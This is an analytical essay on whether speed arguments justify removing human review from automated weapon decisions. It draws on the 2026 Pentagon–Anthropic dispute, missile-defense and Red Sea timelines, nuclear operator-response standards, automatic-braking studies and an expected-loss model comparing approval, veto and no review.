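# When Speed Arguments Justify Removing Humans from AI Decision Loops

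## What is the speed argument, and what does it have to show?

The speed argument is the claim that human review of a machine's decision takes too long, so the machine should be allowed to act without it. The US Navy acted on a version of this argument in the 1980s, when it fitted warships with defenses that could fire at incoming missiles automatically. People now make the same argument about drone swarms, interceptors in orbit and software that repairs computer networks under attack.

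Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the speed argument in March 2026 on the All-In podcast episode *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026). He described a Chinese hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound. The United States would have 90 seconds before the missile separated and released decoys, after which the defenders would no longer know which object carried the payload. Michael wanted to hit the missile from space before then, using Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield with weapons in orbit. He said a person reacts too slowly to do this and may not be able to tell by eye what to shoot at.

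His argument depends on the harm a mistake could do at least as much as on the need for speed. He called an autonomous response "pretty low risk" because it would happen in space, against something already on its way to hit the United States. He reasoned the same way about a laser that guards sleeping soldiers against drones, because a mistake would only mean missing a drone. He would accept less risk over a densely populated area, and he said that systems posing a real risk to civilians were not ready to launch.

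But he was counting only misses as mistakes. A defense can also commit a wrongful engagement, firing at something it should have left alone, such as a friendly or civilian aircraft. Friendly aircraft do fly over military bases. Even in space, an interceptor fired at a satellite launch mistaken for an attack would destroy another country's rocket, possibly a nuclear power's. The phrase "trying to hit you" assumes that someone or something has already identified the target correctly.

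Michael told the story to explain a dispute with Anthropic, the company whose Claude models the Pentagon was using on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A week before the podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He also wrote that such weapons may one day be critical to national defense, and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the company responded to the podcast by pointing to another passage of the statement, in which Amodei accepts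 that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The two sides were closer on the missile itself than their quarrel suggests. An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, that every draft of the company's contract language would have permitted missile defense. Michael agrees that Anthropic offered him exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for a drone swarm. He turned them down because he could not predict every use the military would have for AI over the next 20 years. Michael also says Amodei told officials to call if they needed a further exception, which would be absurd in the middle of an attack, but Anthropic calls that account "patently false". The two sides were divided over whether a case like the missile supports a general permission. The missile is about the most favorable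 case for the speed argument, and a general permission would also cover many cases where the argument is much weaker.

The dispute is now in the courts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, a month after a San Francisco judge struck down a parallel one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it.

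### Where the person stands

Part of the confusion in this debate is over terms. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and people routinely mix up the narrower categories. A more useful starting point is Human Rights Watch's division of these weapons by what a person can still do when the weapon is about to fire.

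When a human is in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves the specific action. The US Army's Patriot surface-to-air missile system works this way in its semi-automatic mode. The computer recommends an engagement, and an operator must give the command before the system launches a missile.

With a human on the loop, the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Aegis, the Navy's shipboard air-defense system, has an automatic mode that works this way. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes crews who monitor Aegis in that mode and will step in if they think it is malfunctioning. The crews know they may be too slow, so they work hard on the settings before they switch the mode on.

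A human is out of the loop when the machine acts and no person can intervene in that particular action. The closest air-defense example is a close-in weapon, the radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last protection against a missile. Sailors can switch the gun off, but when it is in automatic mode and a missile is seconds away, nobody has time to judge that engagement. The human's role can therefore change without any change to the hardware. A Patriot crew can change it by flipping a switch, and an Aegis crew whose veto would arrive too late is out of the loop for that shot, regardless of what the manual calls the mode.

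The Cove essay rejects the phrase "out of the loop" because someone still has to program such a weapon, set its limits and turn it on. It prefers "human starts the loop", and uses that term for close-in weapons, Patriot and the most automatic setting of Aegis. The objection is fair, but it shifts the discussion from the single shot to the whole period in which people and machine work together, and engineers have a separate term for that.

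In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, instead of operating it directly. Aegis crews do this over a deployment. Before they sail, they choose the conditions under which the system may engage, and a ship in the crowded Persian Gulf needs different conditions from a ship far out in the Pacific. They then watch how the system behaves and revise the settings with experience. A crew can have supervisory control of Aegis for six months and still be out of the loop for a four-second engagement, so evidence that nobody could have approved a given shot does not settle whether people controlled the weapon. But a crew that chooses settings carelessly and monitors the system inattentively has little supervisory control in practice, even if supervision is its formal role.

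### Four different claims

People who say humans are too slow may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim about latency is that each decision has a deadline too short for a person. Michael's missile is the standard example. The claim holds only if a competent person needs more time than the time budget allows. That budget is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment when action can still work, minus the time the equipment needs. The claim must hold even if only one missile is coming and the operator has nothing else to do. It also applies only to particular tasks. The Cove essay argues for machine-speed defense about as firmly as anyone, yet it accepts only a human in the loop for the drone strikes of its day, because operators had minutes to hours to decide.

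The claim about volume is that there are too many decisions, even if each would be manageable alone. Michael's other favorite scenario, which he described to Pirate Wires (2026), is hundreds of drones descending on a base at night. US weapons policy distinguishes this problem from a shortage of time in the phrase "time-critical or saturation attacks", quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A saturation attack uses more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one.

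A speed argument based on volume claims that there are too many objects for people to review in time. Suppose 200 drones arrive over five minutes and a proper look at each takes ten seconds. Reviewing them all takes 2,000 seconds, and one reviewer has only 300, so the base needs seven reviewers who never pause. For the claim to hold, the base must be unable to supply seven. The drones must also need separate decisions, which is less obvious. If the whole swarm comes from one direction and nothing friendly is in the air, one person can approve fire against all of it with a single decision. Volume overwhelms reviewers when the objects differ in ways that matter, for instance when an airliner or a returning friendly drone may be among them, and those are the conditions in which a mistake by the machine does the most harm.

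Sometimes the defenders' own side creates the volume of decisions. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes reviewers who receive AI-generated target lists faster than they can check them and end up signing off. Commanders, rather than incoming missiles, set that pace, and they could slow it.

A third claim is that jamming or distance may cut the link between the person and the machine. Michael described Russian and Ukrainian drones that lose contact and then search a set area, a "kill box", for the person they came to attack. This has little to do with speed, because the operator might have had ten minutes to decide but has no way to send the decision. For a lost link to justify autonomy, the link has to be likely to fail when the decision is needed, and every fallback, such as turning back or attacking only targets a person has already selected, has to be unacceptable. An older Department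 of Defense directive required roughly the second fallback. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it was not to engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected.

Michael conflated two of these claims when he told Pirate Wires that it is impractical to put people in space to see, target and shoot the missile in 90 seconds. A person on the ground can command a satellite, so his remark supports autonomy only if 90 seconds is too short for that person to act or if the link to the satellite is likely to fail. He may be right about either, but each requires different evidence.

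The last claim is that an opponent will act faster and the slower side will lose. The Cipher Brief piece argues that a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision, while an opponent who removes that person runs it orders of magnitude faster. Its best numbers come from computer security, where an industry tracker found that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack on it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. This is good evidence that attackers have sped up, but weaker evidence that human approval is what slows defenders down, since testing and installing a patch also take time.

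The competition claim holds only if the opponent is really removing its people, the speed gained decides the outcome, and the faster system does not lose more through its own errors than it gains. Competition, unlike the missile, sets no fixed deadline. *When the Court Said Orwellian* quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI systems do not do quite what their users intend. That statement would justify removing a person from almost any decision, because it specifies no decision or time limit.

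### The premises

Neither Michael nor his critics set the argument out step by step. To get from "a person is too slow" to "the machine should act without review", it needs all of the following:

1. Review takes longer than the time available.
2. Nobody can extend that time.
3. The machine is good enough in this setting.
4. Wrongful action costs less than late action.
5. No earlier human decision could do the same work.

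Michael said the defenders would have 90 seconds, which supplies half of the first premise, but he gave no figure for how long a person needs. He did not argue for the second premise. Earlier warning would give the defenders more time, and taking a later shot might too. The 90 seconds end when the decoys appear. The best opportunity has passed by then, but there may be later ones, and Michael spoke of building missile defense in several layers.

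Amodei objects to the third premise, where the words "in this setting" matter. He was writing about frontier AI systems, the large general-purpose models that companies like his sell. The programs that have steered ship defenses for decades are narrow, and engineers can test them against the one job they do. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might sort decoys from missile bodies and choose which weapon to use. People can measure how well a given system does that, but neither man offered an error rate. The Cipher Brief piece, which is sympathetic to autonomy, concedes that there is not yet evidence to justify trust in most of the autonomous capabilities now in view.

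Michael's case is strongest on the fourth premise, but this is also the part that applies least well to other situations. An interceptor that fires wrongly in orbit will probably kill nobody. An administrator can usually undo a bad software patch. Neither fact supports letting a machine fire into airspace that airliners use, even if the deadline there is just as short.

The fifth premise is easy to overlook because the word "loop" draws attention to the last few seconds before a weapon fires. If people can decide in advance what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, it can fire without anyone's approval at the time and still carry out a human judgment. The speed argument would then defeat the demand that a person approve each shot, but it would give no reason to let the machine choose the targets. The Cove essay gives the example of an engineer who sets the trigger of an anti-tank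 mine so that only a heavy vehicle can detonate it. The engineer makes the decision to spare people on foot long before any of them cross the field.

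## How much time is there, and how much does a person need?

Testing the speed argument requires knowing how much time is available for a decision and how much time a person needs to make it. In missile defense, the time available is what remains after subtracting the computers' processing time and the interceptor's flight time.

### A missile coming over the horizon

A low-flying missile aimed at a ship makes a simple example, because the curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. The distance in kilometers at which a radar can first see it is roughly

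4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

with both heights in meters. Take an antenna 20 meters up and a missile flying 5 meters above the water. The radar first sees the missile at about 28 km. At 300 meters per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 92 seconds. At 800 meters per second it arrives in 35.

The crew has only part of that time to decide. Suppose they must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship, their interceptor flies at 900 meters per second, and the sensors and computers need 10 seconds to form a track and prepare a shot. The slower missile takes 75 seconds to come within 5 km. The interceptor's flight takes nearly 6 seconds and processing takes 10, so the crew has about 60 seconds to decide. For the faster missile, they have about 13. These inputs are illustrative.

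To leave time for a second shot, the crew has to fire the first interceptor early enough to see whether it missed. If that check takes five seconds, the first interceptor must meet the slower missile about 8 km out, and the crew loses 14 seconds of decision time. Against the faster missile, the first interception would have to be more than 13 km out, and the defense would be seven seconds short even if the decision took no time.

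| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 800 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon to ship | 92 s | 35 s |
| Decision time with one shot | 60 s | 13 s |
| Decision time with a second shot in reserve | 46 s | none |

So removing the person would not give the ship time for a second shot at the faster missile. The ship could fire two interceptors together, which takes no extra time but uses up its supply twice as fast.

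### Ballistic missiles, and the price of 30 seconds

The time available to stop an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) depends mostly on where in its flight the defenders choose to hit it. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the engines burn for two to five minutes, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and the final descent takes less than a minute.

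The long middle phase of a missile's flight leaves plenty of time for a person to decide, but a light decoy follows the same path through empty space as a heavy warhead. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, calls this problem unsolved despite decades of work. Hitting the missile while its engines burn, known as boost-phase interception, avoids most decoys but leaves very little time.

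Wright considers a solid-fuel missile that burns for 180 seconds. Satellites cannot reliably detect it during the first 30 seconds. The defense then needs about 15 seconds of tracking to estimate where an interceptor could meet it, so the earliest possible shot comes 45 seconds after launch. The interceptor must hit at least 5 seconds before the engines stop, because after that the warhead has nearly all the speed it needs. That leaves 130 seconds for both the decision to fire and the interceptor's flight, so a 30-second decision gives the interceptor 100 seconds to reach the missile.

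A shorter flight means each interceptor has to be faster, or more have to be in orbit so that one is always close enough. Both studies calculate how much decision time adds to these requirements.

| Defense in orbit | No decision time | 30 seconds to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interceptors needed for one liquid-fuel ICBM (APS) | 400 | 500 |
| Interceptors needed for one solid-fuel ICBM (APS) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
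| Interceptors needed for ten solid-fuel ICBMs (APS) | 16,000 | 36,000 |
| Mass of each satellite, with 2,000 spaced evenly (Wright) | 855 kg | 2,490 kg |

APS puts the initial cost of the 400-interceptor system at $8 billion to $13 billion. At the same price per interceptor, 30 seconds of decision time would add $2 billion to $3 billion for the liquid-fuel missile and $40 billion to $65 billion for the solid-fuel one. Cheaper rockets could reduce these sums a lot. But when an official says there is no time for a person to decide, he partly means that the time would cost too much. That may be a good reason, but it is different from physical impossibility, and a legislature could reasonably disagree with it.

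A fully automatic system could not recover the whole 30 seconds either. In the APS study, "decision time" covers checking whether the launch is an ICBM, some other missile or a trick, and whether the defense is working properly. A computer needs evidence for those judgments too, and some of it doesn't exist at 45 seconds. Wright points out that between 30 and 45 seconds the missile travels less than 10 km, too short a distance to reveal much about its type or destination. By 75 seconds its first stage has burned out, and the defense can tell whether it uses solid or liquid fuel. An interceptor fired too early also needs extra fuel to correct its course, and may be wasted on a missile that posed no threat.

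If the burn is short enough, even an automatic defense is too slow. Lamb (2026), in *Golden Dome*, considers a submarine-launched missile that could reach a US city after burning for only 100 seconds. If the defense fires at 75 seconds, its interceptors have 25 seconds to reach the missile, which he calls a practical impossibility. Firing automatically at 45 seconds would give them 55 seconds. Lamb also cites a 1985 government report that described ICBM designs with burns of 60 seconds or less, which would leave an automatic defense about 15 seconds. The speed argument works only for deadlines that a machine can meet and a person can't, and in boost phase that range is fairly narrow.

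### Testing the 90 seconds

Michael's figure fits the boost-phase timeline reasonably well. Lamb, who chaired the 2025 APS study, allows 30 seconds to detect a launch, 15 to compute the first trajectory, 30 to identify the missile and determine whether it is attacking, and 45 to 75 for the interceptors to reach it. If the count starts once the defense has a trajectory, the remaining steps take 75 to 105 seconds, and Michael's 90 is in the middle of that range. A 2012 study by the US National Academies gives a wider range for the time from detecting a launch to the end of boost, which is often as little as a minute and unlikely to exceed 250 seconds.

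On Lamb's timeline, though, the interceptor's flight takes up most of the 90 seconds. A person would have about 30 seconds, and would spend some of that time waiting for data. Michael's figure therefore overstates the time a person would have, and using 30 seconds instead would have strengthened his case.

The figure fits much less well if "hypersonic missile" means a glider, which flies unpowered through the upper atmosphere after a rocket accelerates it. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, calculate that a typical glider would fly at an altitude of 28 km at Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound) and 38 km at Mach 10. At those altitudes, the horizon formula gives a ship's radar a line of sight to the glider from roughly 700 to 800 km away. If the radar is powerful enough to detect the glider at that range, the ship has nearly 8 minutes of warning at Mach 5 and about 4.5 at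 Mach 10. Satellites might detect the launch even earlier. CBO's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* gives flight times of roughly 15 to 30 minutes for the gliders and other hypersonic missiles that the US military is developing.

So 90 seconds is the time left for one particular shot, not the total warning. Michael could reply that the later shots are poor, and Wright and Tracy give him some support. They find that the Navy's SM-3 interceptor cannot engage anything below about 100 km, and the Army's THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) anything below about 40 km. Neither could hit a glider slower than about Mach 10 during its glide. That leaves short-range systems such as Patriot, which protect small areas.

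### How long people take

The best recent evidence on how much time a person needs comes from US destroyers in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, who control part of Yemen, began firing anti-ship ballistic missiles in late 2023. Commander Justin Smith of the USS Mason told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that his ship detects such a missile one to two minutes out, and he then has 9 to 15 seconds to decide how to respond. According to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the Mason and three other American warships had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles by then.

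*USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes Commander Jeremy Robertson of the USS Carney describing the steps to reporters. He asks whether the missile is inbound, whether it is within reach of the ship's weapons, and whether anyone on deck could be hurt by the launch. He said the whole sequence takes 9 to 20 seconds.

A decision to fire has five parts: noticing the object, identifying it, consulting others, deciding and acting. Several of these were unusually short in the Red Sea. The crews had spent months expecting attacks, so they noticed quickly. Identification was easier because few friendly or civilian objects move like a ballistic missile. The captain and his watch officers were on the same ship, so nobody had to call a distant headquarters. Robertson stressed that he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, who run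 the fight from the ship's combat information center. A crew that was not expecting an attack and saw a slower object near an airline route would surely take longer.

Both commanders gave estimates. Smith's figure is the time he has, while Robertson's is closer to the time his crew takes. Neither said how often a decision took longer than the top of his range, which a designer needs to know more than the average. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a crew's decisions take 12 seconds or less and one in ten takes more than 25. If the times follow a lognormal curve, the usual lopsided shape with a long tail of slow decisions, the crew would miss a 13-second deadline 44% of the time, although its typical decision is fast enough. It would miss a 60-second deadline about once in 400 tries.

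In the ship example, Robertson's 9 to 20 seconds fit easily into the 60 seconds available for the slower missile. The faster missile leaves 13 seconds, so the crew would only sometimes be quick enough. The claim that a person is too slow is therefore false for the slower missile and partly true for the faster one, even though the ship and crew are the same.

Neither commander said how much of his time goes to thinking and how much to talking. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) lists decision-making, command and control, and signal transmission among the things that can delay the release of an orbiting interceptor. A command relayed through a satellite 36,000 km up arrives in about a quarter of a second, so keeping the operator on the ground adds almost no transmission delay. Reaching the right person, explaining the situation and hearing the order repeated back take longer.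 If each level of command added 10 seconds, a single level would use most of the faster missile's 13-second budget before the person at the top began to consider the decision.

### The last few seconds

On January 30, 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx, the Navy's automatic close-in gun, shot it down. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* reports that this was the first use of Phalanx in the conflict.

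The National (2024) gives the gun's range as around 3 km and its rate of fire as 4,500 rounds a minute. A missile at 300 meters per second crosses 3 km in 10 seconds, and one at 800 meters per second crosses it in less than 4. The gun also needs some of that time to aim, fire and correct. Robertson's crew at its fastest would have used nearly all of the 10 seconds, which makes this one of the clearest practical cases of insufficient time.

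But close-in guns are also used against slower targets, which leave more time for a decision. Three weeks earlier, the British destroyer HMS Diamond had also used guns at close range, against a drone, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer*. A propeller drone flying at 50 meters per second takes a minute to cross 3 km. A rule that lets a close-in gun fire automatically because missiles are fast would also cover targets that a sailor has time to look at.

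The Gravely's escape doesn't prove that people are too slow for the outer layers of defense as well. According to US officials in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. With the illustrative ship and the slower missile, an interception at eight miles leaves about 25 seconds for the decision, which is more than Robertson says he needs. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a defense official declined to say why the longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile on January 30. The crew may have been slow, the radar may have picked the missile up late, or an interceptor may have missed.

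### How nuclear engineers draw the line

Nuclear engineers have spent decades on the similar question of when a plant may rely on an operator to respond to a fault and when the response must be automatic. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took it up in 1978 because existing plants depended on people to act in certain emergencies. Its *Item B-17* gives the example of a pipe break in some reactors, after which operators had to switch the emergency cooling system between modes by hand. The size of the break determined how much time they had.

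The American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) sets the minimum time designers must allow for an operator to respond before they can count on that response in a safety analysis. If the action is needed sooner, it must be automatic. The times include deliberately cautious margins, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper. The society's later *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) also covers how to validate and track the time requirements.

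Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts from the assumption that a plant should be designed to stay safe for the first 30 minutes after a fault without anyone having to act. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* also covers operators who act sooner and designs that depart from this assumption.

By that standard, nearly every missile engagement would be automatic, including those that destroyer captains handle in 15 seconds. The number doesn't transfer to missile defense, because shutting down a healthy reactor mostly just loses electricity, while firing at an airliner kills everyone aboard. The method transfers much better. Anyone who wants to remove a person on grounds of speed should have to state the time available, measure how long real crews take, add a margin, and redo the work when the equipment changes.

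### Buying time

Earlier detection helps most. Raising the illustrative ship's antenna from 20 to 30 meters gains only about 5 seconds against the faster missile. Putting the radar on an aircraft at 3,000 meters extends the horizon to about 235 km and the decision time from 13 seconds to about four and a half minutes, provided the aircraft is on station and its data link works. Boost-phase defense has less room for such gains. According to the APS study, better sensors and machine learning might speed up the trajectory estimate, though nobody has yet quantified by how much. Wright doubts that firing very early would be effective even if it were possible.

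Speeding up the machine can also give the person more time. Doubling the interceptor's speed saves less than 3 seconds when it has only 5 km to fly. Cutting the processing time from 10 seconds to 5 gives the crew 18 seconds instead of 13, which covers most of Robertson's range. Better displays can reduce the time the crew needs. A screen can show at a glance whether a missile is inbound and within reach, which settles two of Robertson's three questions, but it cannot show what the sensors have not yet measured.

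Layered defense lets a crew take longer over the first shot, since a miss is no longer fatal. The Gravely survived because it had another layer. In boost phase the first layer gets only one attempt, so this works only if the later layers are good. Physics Today's *APS study points to severe limits on boost-phase missile defense* reports that the physicists' 2003 study concluded so little time would remain after firing "that the defense could fire only once".

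Commanders can also delegate the decision, which shortens the consulting step and needs no new hardware. Dan Karbler, a retired lieutenant general who led the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, argues in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026) for pushing the authority to fire down to the lowest level possible. He cited a recent incident over El Paso, Texas, in which someone engaged a drone or balloon and the Federal Aviation Administration then shut down the airspace around the city. Karbler saw this as a failure to settle authorities in advance. The incident also suggests a risk of delegation, because the people a unit skips to save time may be the ones who know what else is in the sky.

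## If review would come too late, is that enough to remove it?

If a crew is too slow for some deadline and the weapon needs its approval to fire, some real missiles will get through while people are still deciding. But the same requirement also blocks some shots the machine should not take, even if the crew is too slow to answer. Evidence that review comes late shows the harm review can do, but deciding whether to remove it also requires estimating the harm it prevents.

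Car engineers face a similar trade-off in emergency braking, where a driver may have only a few seconds to respond.

### Warn or brake

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyze a car whose computer can respond to danger by warning the driver or by applying the brakes itself. They call the second response a machine-initiated trading of authority, because the computer takes over a task without the driver asking it to.

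The computer first classifies the traffic as safe or unsafe. If it classifies the traffic as unsafe, for instance because the car ahead is slowing sharply, it checks whether the driver is already braking. It responds only if it detects no braking, and it can be wrong at either step.

Let U mean that the traffic really is unsafe and S that it is safe. Let A mean that the driver is acting and NA that the driver is not. Quotation marks show the computer's classification, so P("U" | U) is the chance that it recognizes an unsafe situation. If the two steps fail independently, the chance of preventing an accident when the traffic is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing is

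Warning: P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA) × P(IA | warning)

Braking: P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA)

where IA means that the driver initiates the right action. That extra factor can't exceed 1, so braking never prevents fewer of these accidents than a warning does. It prevents more whenever drivers sometimes ignore the warning or react too late. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, the warning prevents 75% of the accidents and braking prevents 94%.

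When the traffic is safe and the driver is rightly doing nothing, the chance of a wrongful response is the same for both designs:

Warning or braking: P("U" | S) × P("NA" | NA)

The same error triggers both false warnings and false braking. A false warning annoys the driver and may teach him to ignore the next one, while false braking may cause the car behind to hit him. So the result that braking always prevents more accidents covers only accidents that were already about to happen, and leaves out the ones that braking causes.

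Road data support the first half of the analysis. Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, linked equipment records for 47 million vehicles to police crash reports from 13 US states. Cars with only a collision warning ran into the vehicle ahead 16% less often than cars with neither a warning nor automatic braking. Cars with both ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often. If the cars were otherwise alike, the ratio of these reductions would imply that drivers responded to the warning in time in about a third of the cases where automatic braking would have worked.

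The method can't measure the harm from false braking, though. The researchers used crashes in which a car was hit from behind to estimate how much cars with and without automatic braking were on the road. A car that braked for nothing and was hit from behind would therefore make automatic braking look slightly more effective.

Complaints to regulators give some idea of that harm. In 2025 NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, opened an investigation into about 295,000 Hondas that might brake without cause (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*). It had 475 reports of incidents, including three crashes and eight injuries. If the cars had only been able to warn the driver, the same faults would mostly have produced unnecessary warnings.

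PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by carmakers and the US government, found that earlier generations of automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 44% and newer ones by 53%.

### What drivers accept

Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. Here the computer would have to stop an action instead of supplying a missing one. It could warn the driver, make the steering wheel harder to turn without locking it (soft protection), or cancel the driver's steering (hard protection). The equations have the same form as before. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it also obstructs drivers the most when their lane change is safe.

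Inagaki and Sheridan report that drivers in simulator experiments readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection. They suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from acting as they want.

Inagaki and Itoh (2006) report one such test in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*. Ten students drove on a simulated expressway while answering addition problems every three seconds, which kept them from attending fully to the traffic. In one scenario, a fast car cut in and then braked hard. The students crashed in 7 of 20 runs without help, 2 of 20 with a warning, and none with automatic braking. They rated the warning and the automatic braking as equally acceptable.

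In the lane-change scenario, drivers crashed in 13 of 20 runs without help, 1 of 20 with a warning, and 3 of 20 when the computer cancelled their steering. They rated the cancelled steering as less acceptable than the warning. The difference between one crash and three is too small to show which worked better, but this test doesn't support the prediction that hard protection works better than a warning.

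The resistance may have come more from surprise than from being overruled. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) found that drivers accepted a computer taking over as long as it could not surprise them. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012), a later simulator study, found that hard protection was as acceptable as a warning or a stiffened wheel.

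Inagaki and Sheridan say that the computer in their experiments never misread the traffic or the driver, so its users never experienced a false alarm. An earlier experiment suggests that this reliability matters. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied automation that acted without letting people intervene. People's trust held up when the automation was completely reliable and tended to fall when it was highly but not perfectly reliable.

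A gun resembles the braking case if it fires because its crew has not answered, and the lane-change case if it fires after the crew has told it to hold. A crew that expects the gun to fire despite an order to hold may switch it off altogether.

### Weighing a miss against a wrongful engagement

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value. The designer estimates how often each one misses a real problem and how often each raises a false alarm, then weights the errors by their costs and by how common real problems are. A similar calculation can show when a weapon should need approval. The version here is an illustration, with these inputs:

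- p is the chance that a track is hostile.
- d is the chance that the machine flags a hostile track, and f the chance that it flags a harmless one.
- r is the chance that approval to fire at a real threat arrives in time.
- v is the chance that review stops a shot at a harmless track the machine has flagged.
- M is the cost of a miss, and W the cost of a wrongful engagement.

Assume that every shot hits. The expected loss per track, meaning the average over many tracks, is then

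With approval: p·(1 − d·r)·M + (1 − p)·f·(1 − v)·W

Without approval: p·(1 − d)·M + (1 − p)·f·W

Subtracting one from the other shows that removing approval lowers the expected loss when

p·d·(1 − r)·M > (1 − p)·f·v·W

The left side is the harm from real threats that the machine flagged but the crew approved firing on too late, and the right side is the harm from wrongful shots that review would have stopped.

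For example, a machine might flag 98% of hostile tracks (d = 0.98) and 2% of harmless ones (f = 0.02). Reviewers might approve shots at real threats in time in 60% of cases (r = 0.6) and stop 70% of wrongful shots (v = 0.7).

During a missile barrage, 90% of tracks might be hostile. Out of 10,000 tracks, the machine flags 8,820 of the 9,000 missiles and 20 of the 1,000 harmless objects. Requiring approval lets 3,528 flagged missiles through because the answer comes too late, and it prevents 14 wrongful engagements. Removing approval is better unless a wrongful engagement is more than 252 times as bad as a miss.

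Suppose the same machine and crew face a crowded sky with 100,000 tracks, of which one in a thousand is hostile. The machine flags 98 of the 100 missiles and 1,998 harmless aircraft. Approval comes too late to stop 39 of the flagged missiles, but review prevents about 1,399 wrongful engagements. Keeping approval is better unless missing a missile is more than about 36 times as bad as a wrongful engagement.

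The crew is late equally often in both cases, but 99.8% of alarms are real in the barrage and under 5% are real in the crowded sky. For this machine and crew, removing human review is better when W/M is less than 28 times the odds that a track is hostile, p/(1 − p). If the two errors are equally bad (W = M), the break-even point is about one hostile track in 29. The share of hostile tracks can fall below that point in an afternoon, as a barrage ends and friendly aircraft return. The Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in Iraq in 2003 were operating in conditions much more like the crowded sky.

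Even if review would always come too late, that is not enough to justify removing it. A weapon that requires approval would then never fire, so r = 0 and v = 1. In the crowded sky, never firing is still better than firing at every alarm unless a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a wrongful engagement. If it is not, the speed argument would be a reason to leave the weapon switched off.

### When nobody answers

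A designer can also keep the person but replace approval (in the loop) with a veto (on the loop), so the weapon fires if nobody answers instead of holding fire. Approval and veto are adjacent levels on Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation (5 and 6 in the version reproduced in Inagaki, 2005, *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*).

The 70% chance that approval stops a wrongful shot comes partly from lateness and partly from the crew's judgment. Suppose the crew answers 60% of alarms in time, whether they are real or false. The other 40% of false alarms lead to no shot because nobody answered in time. To reach 70%, the crew must reject half of the false alarms it does answer in time. So more than half of the protection in this example comes from lateness, which also blocks shots at real targets.

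A veto removes that accidental protection, so the crew stops only the 30% of wrongful shots it rejects in time. The table assumes for now that the crew never rejects a real threat and that waiting for a veto does not delay the shot.

| | Approval | Veto | No review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrage, 10,000 tracks: threats missed | 3,708 | 180 | 180 |
| Barrage: wrongful engagements | 6 | 14 | 20 |
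| Crowded sky, 100,000 tracks: threats missed | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Crowded sky: wrongful engagements | 599 | 1,399 | 1,998 |

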